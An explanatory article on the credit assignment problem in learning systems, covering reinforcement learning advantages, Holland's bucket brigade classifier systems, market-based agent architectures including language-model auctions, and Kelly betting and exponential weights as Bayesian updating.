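# The credit assignment problem for learning agents and its links to belief updating

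## What the credit assignment problem is

Credit assignment is the problem of using feedback about how well a system did as a whole to decide which of its parts or choices to strengthen and which to weaken. The term comes from early research on artificial intelligence, but the problem arises for anything that learns from results, including animals and companies. For example, a program that learns chess by playing makes perhaps forty moves in a game and then receives a single number: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, or 0 for a draw. Suppose it wins. The last move gave checkmate, but a quiet pawn move much earlier may have decided the game. The program may also have blundered on move 12 and won only because the opponent missed the right reply. It receives the same +1 in every case, so if it makes all forty moves more likely in future games, it strengthens any blunder along with the rest.

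Marvin Minsky described the problem in much the same terms in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A game of chess or checkers has a definite result but involves a vast number of internal decisions, so "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Minsky quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that one win, loss or draw per game held enough information "to permit any learning at all over available time scales". Minsky endorsed Newell's solution, which was to break the task into goals and subgoals and reinforce each subgoal when the program reached the goal above it, so that the program could learn from many results within one game.

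Minsky also considered dividing credit equally, so that if a task takes a million decisions, each gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this works in machines whose adjustable connections are largely independent of one another, but such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. It worked badly in a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to compute the logical AND of two bits. Friedberg's system generated a random program, ran it and recorded whether it succeeded. After a success, it raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same places again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance. After a series of modifications, it was still a little worse than chance. Minsky thought the method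 failed because an instruction is useful only as part of a group, such as a subroutine, so its individual record of successes means very little.

Researchers still disagree about how to define credit mathematically. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect six later paraphrases of Minsky's question and find agreement only on the informal idea. They define the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Research on the problem is active in language model training, where *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 56 methods.

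Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, uses a much wider definition in the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Someone doing a task follows a strategy made of interacting pieces and tries to adjust it using feedback about how well the task is going. The pieces might be rules in a program, weights in a neural network or employees of a firm, and the feedback might be a reward signal or a quarterly profit. Voters who judge politicians by their record are assigning credit in this sense, and Bayes' rule does something similar when it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted well. Because the definition covers nearly all learning, calling something a credit assignment problem in Demski's sense explains little by itself, but it is useful for comparing learning rules that developed in separate fields. The definition also includes the interaction between pieces, which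 Friedberg's system ignored when it reinforced instructions.

### Credit over time and credit among parts

Tavakoli's 2021 doctoral thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, separates two problems that the chess example combines. Temporal credit assignment divides the credit for an outcome among the actions in a sequence. For example, a player who loses on move 40 wants to know whether the mistake came on move 12 or move 31. Structural credit assignment divides the credit for a single action among the components that produced it. When a neural network reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, for instance, thousands of weights contributed to the answer. A chess program built on a neural network has both problems, because it must find the move that lost the game and then the weights to change to avoid repeating it.

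Backpropagation is a standard method for structural credit assignment in neural networks. In the simplest case, an input x is multiplied by a weight w₁ to give h = w₁x, and h is multiplied by a second weight w₂ to give the output y = w₂h. If the correct output is d, a common measure of error is E = ½(y − d)². The chain rule gives the effect of w₁ on the error as a product of the effects along the path, dE/dw₁ = (y − d) · w₂ · x, and training moves w₁ a small step in the direction that reduces E. In a large network, one backward pass computes this derivative for every weight. But the calculation requires the correct output d, and a chess program that has just lost receives only a reward of −1, with no correct move to compare with its own.

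*Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), a retrospective by one of the field's founders, separates two kinds of learning by whether the system learns from errors or from rewards. An error measures the distance between what a system did and what it should have done, while a reward only evaluates what it did. A film critic can give a film two stars without knowing how to make it better, and could even base the score on the audience's faces without seeing the film. Barto adds that confusing the two held research back, because several early groups believed they were studying trial and error when their machines were correcting known errors.

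### What the learner gets to observe

Demski draws a further line between offline and online learning. In offline learning, whole strategies compete on a fixed measure: an engineer runs fifty walking gaits for a robot on the same track and keeps the fastest. In online learning there is one stream of experience, and nobody can rerun it. An agent might take the critical action at time 12 and see the payoff only at time 32, after many other actions and perhaps other rewards. The engineer has a function to optimise, and can use any search method that climbs it. The online agent has no such function until it finds some way to connect time 12 with time 32. (Reinforcement learning researchers often use "offline" for something else, namely learning from a fixed log of past experience.)

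Even an agent that can match every reward to the right action may lack something it needs. A gambler at a row of slot machines knows perfectly well which pull produced the coins, and still has no idea what the next machine would have paid. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a textbook on choices of this kind, distinguishes the cases by what the learner observes after each round:

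- With full feedback, the learner finds out how every option would have scored. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did.
- With bandit feedback, the learner finds out only the score of the option it chose. A news site that shows a visitor one headline observes a click or no click, and nothing about the headlines it left out.

Bandit feedback lacks counterfactuals, which are what would have happened had the learner acted differently. The learner can find out about other options only by trying them, and each trial uses a round it could have spent on the option that looks best so far. Assumptions can supply some of the missing information. In Slivkins's example, a shop sells a song and chooses the price for each customer. If a customer buys at one price, the shop can infer that the same customer would have bought at any lower price. That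 inference is only as reliable as the shop's belief about how customers behave.

Prediction, by contrast, usually comes with full feedback. If a forecaster gives rain a 30 per cent probability and it rains, they can work out exactly how a 60 per cent forecast would have scored. Demski uses this contrast to argue that learning to act depends on learning to predict.

### Rewards, returns and advantages

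Most technical work on credit assignment uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, which in the basic model includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. In an episodic task, such as a game, the interaction ends and a new one starts afresh. In a continuing task, the interaction may never end.

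What the agent tries to make large is the return, the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent pursues only the immediate reward. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and Murphy also interprets it as an assumption that the interaction stops at each step with probability 1 − γ.

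The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy from then on. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and it is the nearest thing in the field to a standard definition of credit. A toy problem that Pignatelli and colleagues use for intuition shows why. An agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it ends with a reward of 1 or 0. If the agent makes three choices, each by tossing a fair coin, and γ = 1, then V is 0.5 at the start because half of all runs succeed. The right first action has a Q of 1 and so an advantage of +0.5, and the wrong one has an advantage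 of −0.5. After the right first action, V is 1 whatever the agent does next, so every later action has an advantage of zero and the first action gets all the credit.

The raw return is a much poorer guide. In one successful run of the same problem with γ = 0.9, the reward arrives on the third action, so the return is 0.81 counted from the first choice, 0.9 from the second and 1 from the third. An agent that reinforced each action in proportion to the return after it would give the most credit to the last choice, which made no difference. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticizes discounting in general for assuming that actions close to a reward deserve more of the credit, whether or not they had anything to do with it. Over many runs the agent can discover that both options at the last step lead to the same result, but it can't make that comparison from a single run. The advantage does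 include the comparison, but it depends on V and Q, which are expectations that a learning agent must estimate from samples.

### Beliefs and expected utility

Decision theory describes choice in more general terms. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A 30 per cent chance of 10 is worth 3, so the agent prefers it to a certain 2. Murphy points out that the standard goal of reinforcement learning, a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, is an instance of the same principle. The rule requires probabilities but doesn't specify where they come from.

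The usual answer is Bayes' rule. The agent begins with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to whatever the agent might observe, and the probability it gave to what the agent did observe is its likelihood. The posterior, the new probability of the hypothesis, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

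Suppose a slot machine pays on either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of pulls, and a gambler thinks the two rates equally likely. One payout raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the gambler will almost surely find out which.

The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers is called realizability, or the grain of truth. Suppose this assumption fails because the machine in fact pays half the time. Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of the generous hypothesis by four and each miss divides them by four, so the odds never settle. After 100 pulls, the numbers of payouts and misses typically differ by about eight, which leaves the gambler with odds of some 65,000 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. Demski says little about Bayesian models in the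 essay to avoid assuming a grain of truth.

In theory, Bayes' rule and expected utility together fully specify how an agent should learn and act. The agent holds beliefs about how its environment responds to actions, updates them by treating each reward as another observation, and follows the policy with the highest expected return. It doesn't need a separate step to work out which past action deserves credit, because the answer is implicit in its revised beliefs. Murphy notes that an agent that could do this calculation would also balance trying new options and using familiar ones in the best possible way, but he calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" in the general case where part of the environment is hidden. The agent also shares the gambler's problem, since its beliefs are only as good as the set of hypotheses it started from.

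### Questions to ask of a learning rule

Rules for assigning credit differ in the feedback they rely on and in what the learner must assume to use it. The feedback may be a known error, a score for every option, or a single number at the end of a long run. Friedberg's system in effect assumed that instructions succeed or fail independently of each other. Other rules assume that experience divides into separate episodes, or that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses.

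It also matters what the rule guarantees when its assumptions hold and how it fails when they are false. Many guarantees limit regret, the reward lost relative to the best alternative in some stated class. Such a limit means little if every alternative in the class is bad. When their assumptions are false, some rules only learn slowly, while others, like the gambler's at the fifty-fifty machine, can become nearly certain of something untrue.

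## Holland's classifier systems: rules that pay one another

In the 1970s John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm, designed a learning program made of many small rules that pay one another for the chance to act. Friedberg's program had rewarded every instruction in a successful run equally, but in Holland's design a rule earns credit from the rules that act after it. A rule that sets up a later success can therefore gain strength without ever receiving a reward directly. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, traces the idea from Holland and Judith Reitman's first program in 1978, which learned a maze with seven locations, to the standard version Holland described in 1980.

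### Rules, messages and bids

Holland called the rules classifiers. Each has a condition and an action, both written as short strings. A condition may contain 0, 1 or #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. The system also has a message list, a shared board that holds a coded description of the environment along with any messages the rules posted on the previous step. Each cycle has five steps:

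1. The system puts the current description of the environment on the message list.
2. It finds every rule whose condition matches something on the list.
3. The matching rules bid against one another, and the highest bidders win. In many versions a higher bid only raises the chance of winning.
4. The winners post their own messages for the next cycle, and some of these messages make the system act, for example by turning left.
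5. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages it matched.

Each rule has a number called its strength, from which it makes its bids. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), Holland set the bid at a small fraction of the rule's strength. The fraction was larger for conditions with fewer # symbols, because he assumed that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant. The winner loses its bid, which the rules that supplied its messages share equally. When the environment delivers a reward, the rules active at that moment share it. The name "bucket brigade" comes from the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Each rule exchanges strength only with the rules directly before and after it, so the system needs no record of long sequences.

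From time to time, a genetic algorithm picks strong rules as parents, recombines pieces of their strings, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. Strength therefore determines both which rules act and which become parents.

### Reward moving back along a chain

Suppose rule A responds to the environment, rule B responds to A's message, and rule C responds to B's message and then earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and no other rule competes. In round 1, A and B each pay 10 and get 10 back from the next rule, while C pays 10 and collects 50, so only C's strength rises, to 140. In round 2, C bids 14 instead of 10, so B makes a profit of 4. In round 3, B bids 10.4 and A makes its first profit, of 0.4.

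| After round | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 4 | 101.5 | 120.9 | 237.6 |
| 20 | 229 | 343 | 451 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |

All three strengths approach 500, where each rule bids 50 and receives 50. But the effect of a reward moves back only one link per round, and it is weak when it arrives. Holland accepted that a rule n steps before the reward needs about n repetitions to benefit, and proposed a remedy for long sequences. A general rule such as "going home" could stay active for the whole journey. It would share in the reward on arrival, and on the next trip it would pass more strength to the rule that started the journey, whatever route the system took in between. This depends on the genetic algorithm finding a rule that is active for the right stretch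 of time.

Holland also expected the bidding to organise rules into defaults and exceptions. A general rule that is often wrong can survive if it profits often enough. A more specific rule can outbid it in the cases where the general rule is wrong, which saves the general rule from paying for its mistakes. The specific rule's bidding advantage is temporary, because in the steady state a rule's bid equals its average income, however specific the rule is. The exception therefore keeps winning only if it earns more.

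### How close this is to temporal-difference learning

The bids in the example act as estimates of future reward. Suppose a rule bids a fixed fraction β of its strength. If it wins with a bid of b, receives a reward r, and then receives the next winner's bid b′, its own next bid is

b + β(r + b′ − b)

In round 2, for example, B's bid rises from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (14 − 10) = 10.4. The formula has the same form as temporal-difference learning, which moves a situation's estimated value towards the reward that follows plus the estimated value of the next situation.

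One difference is that Holland's rule has no discount factor. A chain of thirty rules leading to a reward of 50 settles at the same bids as a chain of three, so the bids don't favor the shorter route. Bull recounts that Stewart Wilson ran into this problem in 1985 with a simulated animal that searched a grid for food. In 1994 Wilson introduced a simplified classifier system, ZCS, whose payments include a discount.

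The bids also decide which rule acts. A payment in one round can therefore change which rule wins the next, and so change the income of every earlier rule in the chain. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an early convergence proof for temporal-difference methods leaves out this competition. They knew of no proof that any of the earlier payment schemes leads the whole system to good decisions.

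### Parasites

The bucket brigade pays a rule for sending a message that a later rule matched, whether or not the message was useful. Suppose rule P responds to the environment at the same moment as B and posts the same message, but does nothing else. C now splits its bid of 50 between them. P and B both settle at a strength of 250 and a bid of 25, and A's income halves too. B is as useful as before, but a competing rule that leads to a reward of only 40 can now outbid it. The genetic algorithm can make this worse by copying P, since each copy takes a further share of C's payment.

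Holland mentioned the case where both rules act together but analyzed only a milder one, in which the parasite acts in place of the useful rule. The environment is then not in the state C requires, so C often fails to act, and the parasite keeps paying for its turns without earning anything back. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, parasites proved hard to eliminate. A rule could in principle select which suppliers to pay, but that selection is itself a difficult credit assignment problem, and the rules are meant to be tiny.

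The difficulty split the field. The approach that kept Holland's payments between single rules became known as the Michigan approach, after his university. De Jong and Smith founded the Pittsburgh approach, in which a genetic algorithm breeds complete rule sets and scores each set by its overall performance. Rules in this approach have no strength of their own, so a parasite gains nothing from its neighbours' work, although a useless rule can still survive in a good set. The system has to test many whole strategies to learn anything, and Demski notes that this meant giving up Holland's aim of learning online. Demski compares the Pittsburgh approach to Bayesian updating on whole hypotheses. The Michigan approach is more like belief propagation, which spreads many small updates through a network of connected beliefs, although Demski considers the bucket brigade a very poor approximation of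 it.

### XCS: rating rules by their accuracy

Wilson's XCS (1995) still evaluated single rules but changed the criterion for a good rule. The six-bit multiplexer, a standard test for classifier systems, shows why a change was needed. The first two bits are an address that selects one of the other four, and the correct answer is the selected bit's value. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1,000 and a wrong one earns 0. If address 00 refers to the first data bit, then the rule "001###, answer 1" is always right. The rule "##1###, answer 1" ignores the address and is right in five cases out of eight, so it earns 625 on average. It also matches four times as many inputs, so it has many more chances to earn reward. A system that judges rules by their total reward can easily keep and copy it.

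In XCS, each rule predicts the payoff that will follow its action, and the system keeps a running average of the prediction's error. A rule's accuracy is highest when this error is below a small threshold and falls as the error rises above it. The rule's fitness, which decides how often the genetic algorithm copies it, depends on its accuracy relative to the other rules that recommended the same action at the same time. To choose an action, the system averages the payoff predictions for each action, giving more weight to fitter rules. In tasks with several steps, the payoff includes the discounted best prediction at the next step.

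XCS therefore also keeps rules that are reliably wrong. The rule "001###, answer 0" never receives a reward and predicts exactly that, so it is perfectly accurate. The system ends up with a map of the reward each action would bring in each situation. It also tends towards rules that are as general as possible without losing accuracy, because the more general of two equally accurate rules takes part more often and so reproduces more. Wilson demonstrated this on multiplexers and a maze, and Bull reports that later work by Butz and colleagues supported the explanation mathematically.

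The original XCS had no message list, so a rule like P could not collect payments for a useless message. It also had no internal memory, which Lanzi and Wilson later added to solve mazes where different places look the same. Rating rules by accuracy also has drawbacks. A later system, UCS, built for tasks where the right answer is known, does not keep XCS's map of bad actions, and it learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks. ZCS, which still rates rules by income, has outperformed XCS on some noisy problems, probably because random rewards make even a correct rule look inaccurate.

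### The Hayek machine: property rights and conserved money

Eric Baum kept Holland's idea of an internal economy but changed how it worked. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Sudhir and Tran-Thanh credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with requiring that payments conserve credit, and Baum with strictly enforcing property rights. In Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, one agent at a time owns the right to act on the world. It acts, collects any reward, and sells the right to the highest bidder. Money enters only as reward from outside, so agents can't get richer as a group by trading among themselves.

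With ownership, the parasite P can no longer take half of C's payment by posting a message alongside B, because C pays only the current owner. P has to outbid C to become the owner. If P then changes nothing, C bids the same as before, so P sells for less than it paid. Agents that run out of money leave the system.

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes the resulting price as a learned estimate of the future reward from using an agent. New agents can enter only if they are worth more than their direct competitors. Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a simulated puzzle about moving blocks between stacks. The program had to discover that the goal was to copy a target stack, and then plan moves like those in the Towers of Hanoi. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that it solved more complex Blocks World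 problems than any earlier learning algorithm. When it received intermediate rewards and simple features of the blocks, it learned to solve arbitrary Blocks World problems efficiently. Intermediate rewards make credit assignment much easier, as Newell's subgoals did, because they shorten the chain of payments. Later experiments in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) started from random computer code and still evolved systems that solved hard problems.

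### Auctions with a proof

Baum had observed that each agent should bid its action value, assuming that the system acts well afterwards. Chang and colleagues looked for auction rules that would make this bid the best one for the agent. An ordinary auction doesn't, because an agent that pays its full value makes no profit. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an agent values its turn at 50 and the best rival bid is 40, it pays 40 whether it bids 45 or 50, so it gains nothing by bidding less than its value.

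However, the rule does not conserve money. The previous agent receives the highest bid, 50, while the buyer pays 40, so the system has to create the other 10. The buyer could bid 1,000 and still pay 40, which would make the previous agent's action look extremely valuable. Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every agent a clone. Two agents with the same abilities place the same value on a turn, so if both bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal and the system creates no money. They prove that truthful bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid, and that the system as a whole acts optimally.

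The proof doesn't show that learning agents will reach that equilibrium. Without clones, for example, two agents that value a turn at 1 and 2 could settle on bids of 100 and 0, because neither could do better by changing its bid alone. Chang and colleagues therefore tested several versions on small problems. One was a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 only at the far end. Without clones, bids in the versions that conserved money ended up close to zero, so almost no credit reached the early positions. The version that created money produced bubbles in which agents moving the wrong way outbid those moving the right way. The best version used clones and passed on exactly the second-highest bid.

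When the experimenters moved the reward from one goal to the other in a two-room navigation task, the economy also adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills, and the single network's weights changed more. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that local payments let parts of a system learn separately, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

### Markets of language models

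Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that perfect clones leave every agent with zero profit, so nobody would enter such a market. This objection matters when agents have different owners, but the designer of a single program can add the clones. In their simulated translation market with one agent for each pair of languages, a lack of competition bankrupted the whole chain. The only possible buyer of a half-finished translation bid almost nothing, so the agents before it couldn't cover their costs. With four slightly different competitors for each pair, every bidding method they tried succeeded, even under Holland's original rule that winners pay what they bid.

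They then built a market in which language models search four collections of documents and sell the results to a model that writes the answer. It succeeded on 73.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single agent using the same small model and 78.8 per cent for a much larger model that cost about ten times as much per task. The market still relied on a central model to score how relevant each agent was. Success fell to 40 per cent when the agents learned to bid with a standard reinforcement learning method, which compared each profit with a running average of past profits. As competition grew and margins shrank, even winning bids earned less than that average, so the method treated them as failures and the agents learned to bid too little.

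*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the Hayek machine with language-model agents that differ only in their prompts. Each new agent bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it one trial, and then never changes its bid. (Baum had found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.) Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and the system copies and varies the rich ones. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up close to the true value of acting if situations recur, payoffs don't drift and the system always has some chance of generating a nearly optimal agent.

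On a set of mathematics problems, the score of a population of agents limited to short outputs rose from 15.9 per cent to 57.0 in the best run, and averaged 43.9 across runs. An unrestricted agent with the same model scored 51.9. On a financial research benchmark, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 48.0 without the auction and 26.0 without the step that replaces failed agents with revised versions. Most of the gain on this benchmark seems to come from rewriting prompts after failures, with the auction adding a little.

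Bankruptcy also can't remove every parasite. Qi and colleagues show that when agents collude, their payments to one another cancel out, and the group survives as long as its outside income covers its costs. A useless agent can then avoid bankruptcy if a profitable partner keeps paying it.

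## Bayes' rule as credit among hypotheses

Holland and Baum passed money between the parts of a program that chooses actions. Bayes' rule only revises beliefs, but it also works like a market. Each hypothesis is a trader that bets on the next observation, and its share of the total wealth is its probability. Every bet settles as soon as the observation arrives, so credit does not have to travel back along a chain of payments.

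### Hypotheses as bettors

The traders need a rule for how much to bet. Staking everything on a favourable gamble gives the highest expected profit, but doing so repeatedly will almost certainly leave a bettor broke. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, sets the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose a ticket costs m and pays 1 if it rains, and a bettor gives rain a probability of p. If p is above m, the bettor stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on rain. If p is below m, they stake (m − p)/m of it on a dry day.

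Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, each have a prior probability of 0.5. The probability of rain is 0.8 under H₁ and 0.4 under H₂. If a bet that pays 1 when it rains is priced at 0.6, H₁ bets on rain, H₂ bets against it, and their bets match exactly. The hypothesis that bet on the wrong outcome loses its stake to the other.

| | Wealth before | Forecast of rain | Stake | Wealth after rain | Wealth after a dry day |
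|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 1/2 | 0.8 | 1/4 on rain | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| H₂ | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/6 on a dry day | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. After rain, the posterior of H₁ is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that this holds for any number of Kelly bettors. The price that balances their bets is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth:

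m = Σ wᵢpᵢ

If the event happens, bettor i's wealth goes from wᵢ to wᵢpᵢ/m, where pᵢ is the probability the bettor gave the event and m is the market price. This is Bayes' rule, with wealth as the prior and the price as the overall probability of the event. A hypothesis gains weight only if its probability for the event was higher than the price. The price is therefore a baseline, much as a state's value is when calculating the advantage of an action. The proof assumes that bettors take the price as given and don't treat it as evidence about what others know.

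In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 bettors equal wealth and fixed random beliefs about an event whose true probability was 0.5. The market price still closely followed the event's observed frequency, as wealth moved to the more accurate bettors. When the event had happened in 10 of 15 trials, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3, and the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly.

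Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount on a belief between one's own and the market price. When all 100 bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price followed a frequency weighted toward recent trials and stayed volatile long after the observed frequency had settled.

The same market can also divide credit over time. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, imagines Bob and Alice forecasting a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80, 50, 50 and 80 per cent, and Alice gives it 50, 50, 80 and 80. The home team wins, and their average log loss is identical because they made the same four forecasts in a different order. But if they bet against each other every quarter, starting with $50 each, Alice ends about $9 ahead because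 Bob twice moves to her position one quarter late. As in Holland's chains, credit comes from a later estimate before the final result arrives, so it depends on that estimate being sound. The two agree by the last quarter, which cancels all their bets, so Alice would have kept her gain even if the home team had lost.

### Regret against the best hypothesis

A forecast's log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0.8 costs 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. Let L be the market's total loss after T rounds and Lᵢ the total loss of hypothesis i, which started with wealth wᵢ. Multiplying the gains and losses from each round gives the hypothesis's final wealth:

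wᵢ · exp(L − Lᵢ)

No bettor can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The market's regret against any hypothesis is therefore at most ln(1/wᵢ), however long the sequence. With 100 equally likely hypotheses the limit is 4.6, which is the log loss from giving an event a probability of 1 per cent and then seeing it happen. Over 10,000 days this averages less than 0.0005 a day. The bound holds even if every hypothesis is false and an adversary who can see every forecast chooses the outcomes.

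The guarantee depends on full feedback. It also concerns only forecasts. Nothing in it limits how badly an agent acts on them.

### Hedge and the size of each update

Computer scientists arrived at nearly the same rule from a different problem, that of following the advice of several experts without knowing which is best. The algorithm, known as Hedge or exponential weights, gives expert i a weight proportional to

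πᵢ · exp(−ηLᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the expert's initial weight, Lᵢ is its total loss so far, and η is a learning rate that sets how strongly each loss affects the expert's weight. The loss can be anything measurable, such as the minutes a commuter loses by following a route planner. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the algorithm follows one expert in each round and incurs that expert's loss, but it observes every expert's loss. Bandit feedback, where the algorithm observes only the loss of the expert it followed, requires a different method.

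With log loss and η = 1, exp(−Lᵢ) is the probability expert i gave to everything observed so far, so the weights are exactly the Bayesian posterior, as *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) points out. A lower η makes the learner more cautious, so in the rain example η = 0.5 would raise the weight of H₁ from 0.5 to 0.59 instead of 0.67. For log loss and other losses of a suitable shape, *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a regret bound of (1/η) ln(1/πᵢ), which at η = 1 is the bound for the Kelly market.

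The two traditions interpret the weights differently. For a Bayesian, the weight of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true. In *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009), which calls its version of the rule the Bayesian Algorithm, the weights measure only past performance, because the experts don't have to follow any strategy. An expert could be a person who changes method every week, and the learner would still do almost as well as the best expert.

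### When every hypothesis is false

The regret bound holds even without realizability, but the best hypothesis may then be a poor one. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a Bayesian considers only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The average loss per round for these hypotheses is higher than for the true probability by 0.028, 0.154 and 0.339, respectively. This excess is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true distribution and the hypothesis. The Bayesian's beliefs almost surely converge to the hypothesis with the smallest excess. After 100 rounds, the odds in favour of 0.8 over 0.9 are typically around 280,000 to 1. The gambler at the fifty-fifty machine never settled on one hypothesis because the two false hypotheses were equally far from the truth.

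The Bayesian in this example could have made perfect forecasts by keeping a fixed weight of 0.8 on the first hypothesis and 0.2 on the third, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. But Bayes' rule credits each hypothesis only for its own forecasts, not for how well it corrects another's. The third hypothesis forecasts very poorly on its own, so its weight goes to zero and the combination is lost. Easley and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a finite set of hypotheses always ends up at a single one, even when a mixture would earn more.

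Easley and colleagues mainly ask which kind of learner keeps its money when different kinds compete in one market. In each round, one of several states occurs at random, with fixed probabilities, and traders divide their wealth among assets that each pay out in one state. Bayesians bet in proportion to their current beliefs. No-regret learners adjust their bets directly, using algorithms that guarantee low regret against the best fixed division of wealth, whatever sequence of states occurs. Easley and colleagues show that the log of the ratio of two traders' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant. A trader therefore survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

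Keeping a share of the wealth in the long run is a much stricter test than an ordinary no-regret guarantee. A Bayesian with a finite set of hypotheses that includes the truth has expected regret that stays below a constant. Good no-regret algorithms have regret that grows with the logarithm of time. Their average regret therefore goes to zero, but their share of the wealth also goes to zero when they compete with such a Bayesian.

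If the set of hypotheses does not contain the truth, the Bayesian's regret instead grows in proportion to time. Any no-regret learner then eventually drives the Bayesian's share of the wealth toward zero, however small the error, but this can take a long time. If the best hypothesis is wrong by ε, the Bayesian can expect to hold at least half the wealth for a time of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, and up to order 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows with the square root of time.

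Easley and colleagues simulated the Bayesian from the example against a learner that used a standard bandit algorithm. For about half of the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held half the wealth, but in the second half of a million-round run, the other learner held nearly all of it almost all the time. That learner had an advantage because its options, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, included the true probability. The simulation illustrates how long a slightly wrong Bayesian can last, but the claim that no-regret learners don't need the true probability among their options rests on the theorems.

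One remedy is to consider every possible probability instead of a short list. Easley and colleagues observe that a Bayesian who spreads a uniform prior over all of them makes the same bets as a version of exponential weights. This Bayesian therefore has the same no-regret guarantee, even if the process isn't steady at all. Its regret grows with the logarithm of time, however, so it does worse than a Bayesian whose short list contains the true probability.

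The update itself can also go wrong. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who has the true hypothesis but makes small random errors when updating. In each round, it gives the new evidence slightly too much weight and its previous beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse, with equal probability. The errors average zero, but their effects multiply, so old evidence gradually loses its weight. A 10 per cent increase followed by a 10 per cent decrease leaves 99 per cent of the original weight, and after 1,000 rounds of such errors less than 1 per cent typically remains. The learner's beliefs therefore never converge.

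### Dividing credit within a hypothesis

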